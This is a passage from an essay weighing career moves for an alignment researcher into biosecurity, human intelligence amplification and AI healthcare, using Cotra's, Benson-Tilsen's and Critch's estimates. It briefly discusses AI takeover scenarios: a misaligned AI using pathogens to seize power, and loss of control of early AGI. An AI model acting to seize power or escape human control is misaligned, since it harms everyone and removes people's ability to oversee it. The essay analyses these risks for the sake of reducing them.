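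If AI raised the existential risk from biology from 2% to 4%, the break-even ratio in the middle row would fall from 1.8 to 0.9, and biosecurity would be the slightly better choice at equal tractability. But Cotra thinks the 1–3% estimate already accounts for people using AI to make weapons and for short timelines to superhuman AI. Only someone who has become more worried since 2025 should raise it on those grounds.

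Her estimate probably leaves out the risk that a misaligned AI uses a pathogen to seize power. That risk is part of the 20–30% for AI, but masks and clean buildings would protect people against it too. If a tenth of a 25% AI risk depended on pathogens, and an AI facing good defences would find another way in half of those cases, solving biosecurity would remove 1.25 points of AI risk in addition to 2 points of biological risk. The break-even ratio would then fall to 1.1. Good defences might also make an attack less attractive to an AI. Cotra considers the overlap between the two risks real but not very large, because a pathogen is only one way for an AI to take over.

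The timing suits someone who expects AGI soon. According to *The Four Pillars*, widespread protection from the first three pillars might be feasible by the end of 2027, before the dates Hassabis gives for AGI. Delays seem likely, since the people who made this forecast are also trying to recruit for the plan, and parts of it had no full-time staff in the second half of 2025. Even a late start could help, because each warehouse of masks protects people whether or not the rest of the plan succeeds, a partial benefit that most alignment research doesn't offer.

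An alignment researcher's existing skills would be most useful where AI safety and biosecurity overlap. AI companies need people to test whether their models could help someone make a weapon, and to find how a reassuring result might be wrong. Funding for this work is growing. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

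However, a RAND strategy summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* warns that determined groups with enough resources can get around restrictions on information and materials. Tests and safeguards at the leading AI companies also do nothing about models that anyone can download and modify. Physical defences work whichever model an attacker used, and far fewer people were working on them when Cotra gave her advice. Our researcher would therefore have to choose between tests and safeguards, where she could be useful soonest, and physical defences, where she is probably needed more.

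## Moving into human intelligence amplification and healthcare

Two former MIRI researchers left the core alignment problem for work that seems even less related to it than biosecurity. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent a decade on alignment and now works on human intelligence amplification because he thinks smarter people would be more likely to solve it. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who was at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, runs a healthcare company. He thinks humanity could die out even if people learn to control AI.

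### Cleverer people as a way back to the problem

In *New cause area* (2026), Benson-Tilsen says that putting more resources into alignment "basically doesn't help at the moment". He would rather spend the next dollar on a global ban on AGI research or on human intelligence amplification. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he sets a goal of having many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above the average. On a normal curve that is about one person in a trillion, so probably no such person is alive. He thinks alignment involves philosophical problems that the present population can't solve in the few decades available.

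This is why he isn't satisfied with cheaper ways to raise intelligence. A commenter on *New cause area* says that removing lead from children's surroundings costs less than a dollar per IQ point. Benson-Tilsen agrees this would be excellent if true, but it would do little to raise the highest intelligence anyone reaches.

He expects exceptionally able people to lower the risk from AI. Some might solve alignment, and others might make the world safe another way, such as by persuading nearly everyone to leave AGI alone for a century. He isn't sure which would matter more. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) adds that people would have less reason to gamble on AGI if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases. AI developers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who were obviously cleverer than them.

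Amplifying human intelligence might bring AGI sooner, since clever people build it. Benson-Tilsen answers that a good outcome needs more new ideas than a bad one. Developers who only want a more powerful AI can learn by trial and error, whereas safety researchers must succeed on the first critical try, so extra brainpower should help safety more. This is plausible, but it assumes that a lack of brainpower limits safety research more than it limits AI development. It also leaves out how people choose their work. If nine in ten of the new geniuses joined AI companies, AGI might arrive before the rest had finished their safety research.

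He also uses the "reversal test", which Nick Bostrom helped devise. He argues that making everyone less clever wouldn't reduce the risk from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so raising it probably reduces the risk. The first step is the weak one, because a less clever population might never build AGI. Benson-Tilsen says that the argument isn't a proof, and in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) he collects reasons why amplification might increase the risk.

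Other people in Benson-Tilsen's field share his hopes. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, invites funders and scientists to join the effort. But Benson-Tilsen gives Yudkowsky's support as one of his reasons, so their agreement shouldn't count as two separate judgements.

### What the biology would have to do

Benson-Tilsen's overview covers these methods, among others:

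| Method | What people would do | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Germline engineering | Start a baby from a cell with many gene variants that go with high intelligence | Preparing the cell so that it develops normally; waiting for the child to grow up |
| Adult gene editing | Put the same variants into an adult's brain cells | Reaching enough cells; a likely ceiling of two or three standard deviations |
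| Brain implants | Connect distant parts of one brain, or two brains, with electrodes | Implants make under 10,000 connections, and a large effect probably needs over a million |
| Neuron transplants | Add more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons | Risky surgery; nobody can grow good enough neurons |
| Brain emulation | Run a scanned brain as software, then improve it | Little knowledge of slow processes in neurons; partial success could produce dangerous AGI |

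All but the first could in principle work on people who are already adults, which would save decades. But current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. A commenter on the overview also warns that wrongly connected neurons do more harm than missing ones. Benson-Tilsen calls germline engineering "the way that will work".

His estimate of its effect starts from polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many gene variants. Existing scores explain about 12% of the variation in IQ, which means that the correlation between score and IQ is about one third. If a laboratory could produce a cell whose score was ten standard deviations above average, then:

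gain in IQ = 10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points

That is less than half of the seven standard deviations he wants. About one person in two thousand, or four million people worldwide, is already that able. But the children would vary around their average, and on a normal curve about 1 in 25,000 of them would reach seven standard deviations. A million such children would include about forty at that level, which probably nobody alive today has reached. The calculation relies on the untested assumption that the scores still work for combinations of genes nobody has ever had.

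The main scientific obstacle is epigenetic. A cell's DNA carries chemical marks that affect which genes are active, and a healthy embryo needs the right marks as well as the right genes. Scientists don't fully understand what those marks should be or how to produce them in an engineered cell. Benson-Tilsen isn't a trained biologist and has offered to pay experts to check his reasoning. He has had some of it checked but isn't fully satisfied with the results, so he is more confident that the method will work than the evidence justifies.

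### Waiting for the children to grow up

AI might speed up the laboratory work on these problems, but the children would still have to grow up. A commenter on *New cause area* expects them to need 20 to 25 years before they can do research. Benson-Tilsen says 15 to 20, since the mathematician John von Neumann was making important contributions at about 20. Benson-Tilsen gives an example in which extra work makes amplified people available in forty years instead of fifty. Subtracting his 15 to 20 years from the forty leaves 20 to 25 years for scientists to finish the work and for the children to do their own research once grown.

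Benson-Tilsen thinks those ten years could lower existential risk by about a percentage point. They help mainly if dangerous AGI would otherwise arrive during them. If there is a 5% chance of that, and amplified people would prevent the catastrophe in a fifth of those cases, the gain is one point. A 5% chance is reasonable for Benson-Tilsen, who thinks nobody should be more than 80% sure that AGI will arrive within fifteen years. But someone who expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 would think it could arrive that late only if a halt delayed it. In the earlier example, the chance of a working international agreement was 2.5%, so even if every such agreement collapsed during those ten years, the gain would be only half a point.

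He accepts most of this. In a comment on *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), he says a pause is important and that he would like something faster but sees nothing likely to work. He also argues that a halt needs amplification, because delaying AGI helps only if people eventually find a way out.

A halt would also give ordinary researchers longer to work, so amplification has to improve on what they would achieve without it. In the log-uniform model from earlier, the field's fifty researchers would have a 47% chance of solving alignment during a fifty-year halt. If forty amplified people joined them for the last ten years and each did the work of ten ordinary researchers, the chance would rise to 61%. If only four of the forty chose alignment, it would be 49%. Benson-Tilsen would presumably reject the 47%, because he thinks the problem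 is beyond present researchers however long they work. If he is right, almost the whole chance of a solution depends on amplification; otherwise, the halt alone would provide most of the benefit, and amplification would be an expensive addition.

### Ethical objections

The strongest opposition to *New cause area* comes from a commenter who thinks effective altruists shouldn't reopen the subject at all. The commenter considers it a form of eugenics, which people have used to justify oppression and genocide. In the commenter's view, discussing it drives away members of the groups who suffered and could damage the movement's work in poorer countries. Benson-Tilsen opposes paying or pressuring anyone to have or not have children. He wants to offer couples a tool, and says he has no interest in differences between ancestry groups.

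Another commenter replies that inventors don't control how societies use their inventions. If one country adopted the technology and its neighbour banned it, people in the first might come to treat those in the second as inferior. Benson-Tilsen expects the children to vary so much, and overlap so much with everyone else, that they wouldn't form a distinct group. He also wants the technology to be cheap and widely available, starting in a liberal democracy. But the first users would probably be rich, as he admits, so the danger would be greatest in the early years.

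A third commenter worries that selecting for intelligence would also select for unsociability or mental illness. Benson-Tilsen cites a genetic analysis of 269,867 people by Savage, Jansen and colleagues (2018). He says that apart from a slight positive correlation with autism, high IQ tends to go with less mental illness. This evidence is reassuring for the ordinary range of intelligence, but it can't show what happens far outside that range.

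The child can't consent to any of this. Benson-Tilsen answers that parents could also choose genes for exceptional health and sanity, which would compensate some of the children. But good genes wouldn't protect the first children if scientists had got their epigenetic marks wrong.

Benson-Tilsen's ethical safeguards weaken his plan as a response to AI. To avoid eugenics, he insists that nobody may pressure parents by appealing to the benefit to humanity, and he thinks the children should do whatever they want with their lives, so nobody could direct them into alignment research. One critic asks how many of today's cleverest people work on reducing existential risk, and suspects that children taught by driven parents that they were superior would have "alignment problems" of their own. Benson-Tilsen argues that the technology would be worth having even without any risk from AI, because it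 would reduce disease. That may well be true, but it is a weaker reason for an alignment researcher who wants to prevent a catastrophe to work on it than for a biologist.

### Why Critch moved to healthcare

Critch began working on the control of AI in 2012. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) puts the chance that people lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result at about 35%. He gives another 50% to a slower extinction, in which people keep control at first but gradually hand the economy over to machines, and that leaves a 15% chance of survival.

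The slower extinction would begin when machines could run mining, construction, manufacturing and freight without people. Those industries could then sustain themselves and keep growing, while industries that serve only people, such as healthcare and farming, declined. Pollution, exhausted resources or war would eventually kill everyone, most likely between 2040 and 2050. Critch thinks 1% to 10% of people would tolerate this and would gain power as it happened. Some would care only about their own goals, and others would see AI as humanity's rightful successor. Obedient AI wouldn't prevent the extinction, because it would be obeying the people who tolerate it.

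His estimates imply that people who escape the first danger still have a 77% chance of dying from the second:

| | Chance of surviving loss of control | Chance of then surviving the handover | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch's estimates | 65% | 23% | 15% |
| If nobody lost control of AI | 100% | 23% | 23% |
| If people prevented the handover | 65% | 100% | 65% |

On these figures, solving alignment completely would add only eight points to the chance of survival. Cutting the second danger by one point, given that the first has been survived, adds almost three times as much as cutting the first by one point. For anyone who puts the second danger below 35%, cutting the first helps more. Critch's main evidence for the size of the second danger is his estimate, from talking to hundreds of AI developers, that between 1% and 10% of them would accept human extinction. That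 is alarming if true, but it is one person's impression, and it doesn't show that those developers could bring extinction about.

He considered the first danger less urgent for him personally because many more people now work on it than when he started. In the earlier estimate of the field's size, 600 people do technical AI safety research. Under logarithmic returns, one more person adds a twelfth as much to a field of 600 as to a field of 50. But that estimate includes only eight people in active agent-foundations groups, so someone who thinks the core problem needs that kind of theory could reasonably disagree that work on it has become crowded.

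Critch wants people to protect the industries that serve them. Companies that make money by keeping people well have a reason to lobby for laws that keep people alive, and the profits to pay for it. He chose healthcare partly because medical AI has to help people while respecting their consent, which is a practical test of what alignment means. He also thinks neither the United States nor China would be alarmed if the other had better hospitals, whereas better education or entertainment might look like propaganda. His company, HealthcareAgents, uses AI to gather patients' medical records, research their questions and prepare them for appointments.

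### What critics say about the plan

A commenter on Critch's post asks how people could keep control of regulation without economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch replies that he has no model in which they could. He argues that people must keep some power to survive, almost by definition, and that they still have some in healthcare because they are its final customers. He thinks there is only about a 15% chance of succeeding, and wants to raise it. His answer doesn't resolve the difficulty, because patients have power as customers only while they have money. If machines did all the paid work, someone would have to give patients that money.

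Other commenters expect machine industries to outgrow everything else so quickly that human industries become negligible, or to take all the resources that hospitals need. One calls the balance between the two kinds of industry "a suspiciously high level of abstraction" and bets that a flaw will appear when somebody works out the details. Another points out that most power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. The difficulty would then be getting them to recognise the danger in time and agree on a response, and a health company does little to help with that.

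One commenter suggests a more direct method. The law already reserves some tasks for qualified doctors, lawyers and auditors, and governments could extend this to other important decisions and exclude machines. Critch also favours rules that require human involvement, but he thinks businesses are more neglected than policy and potentially more powerful. He argues that the release of GPT-4 as a product had far more influence on AI policy than all the earlier reports about AGI.

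If human-serving businesses together cut the second danger by ten percentage points, the chance of survival would rise by 6.5 points. If doubling the effort on alignment solves a tenth of it, as in earlier examples, then by Critch's estimates one more researcher among 600 would raise the chance of survival by about 0.002 points. His company would do more good than that researcher if it contributed even 1/3,300 of the businesses' combined effect. That is possible for a successful company, but his critics doubt that the businesses would cut the danger by ten points. If they would not cut it at all, the company would help only its patients. Critch says he would find that worthwhile even if humanity destroyed itself soon.

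### What would count against each move

Benson-Tilsen leaves the core problem of alignment so that more capable people can return to it, while Critch thinks that solving it wouldn't be enough. An alignment solution or an early AGI could therefore affect their plans very differently. If present researchers solved alignment next year, Benson-Tilsen would lose his main reason for choosing amplification as a response to AI, but by Critch's estimates humanity would still probably die out. If AGI came early, the children Benson-Tilsen's plan relies on would be unborn or still at school. Critch expected AGI by the end of 2029 and chose problems that he thinks will matter most after it.

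The two plans don't compete for money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Critch advises, planned to give $2 million to $4 million in 2026 to projects that enhance people's abilities. Benson-Tilsen helps recommend which projects to support, according to *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*.

The case for Benson-Tilsen's plan would be weaker if ordinary researchers made steady progress on the core problem, if a serious attempt to solve the epigenetic problem failed, or if the most able people turned out to be more likely than others to work on building AGI. Someone could look for evidence of the last of these now by finding out what winners of mathematics competitions do for a living. The clearest evidence against the plan would be AI development continuing without a halt.

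Critch's plan would look worse if careful surveys found that hardly any AI developers accept human extinction, if people kept control of automated industries through ordinary laws and ownership, or if health companies used their influence only to protect their profits. Many of these signs would appear only after AGI, when it might be too late for him to change course, but a survey could be done before then and would be inexpensive.

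### Moving part-time

Critch wrote in 2024 that he still spent one to one and a half workdays a week on the control of AI, through writing, advocacy and helping to fund other people's work. His website lists about a day a week as a research scientist at Berkeley, where he worked full-time from 2017 to 2021, and a few hours for other organisations concerned with AI risk.

Our researcher could do something similar, but a day a week may achieve less than a fifth of what five days would. If keeping up with the field takes half a day a week however much she works, a full-time week leaves four and a half days for research, while a single day leaves half a day, a ninth as much. Working an extra half-day would double her research time. The loss is probably greatest for theory, which needs long stretches of concentration, and smaller for reviewing proposals or advising a funder, which she can do in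 an afternoon using what she already knows.

A part-time move would also let her keep her colleagues in alignment, and she would hear if someone found a more promising approach. If she had written down which results would bring her back, she could recognise them. Critch gives a rough condition of this kind for moving away from work on risk. He writes on his website that he might switch to thinking more about the benefits of AI if extreme risks seemed to be getting enough attention from researchers, but he doesn't say how much would be enough.
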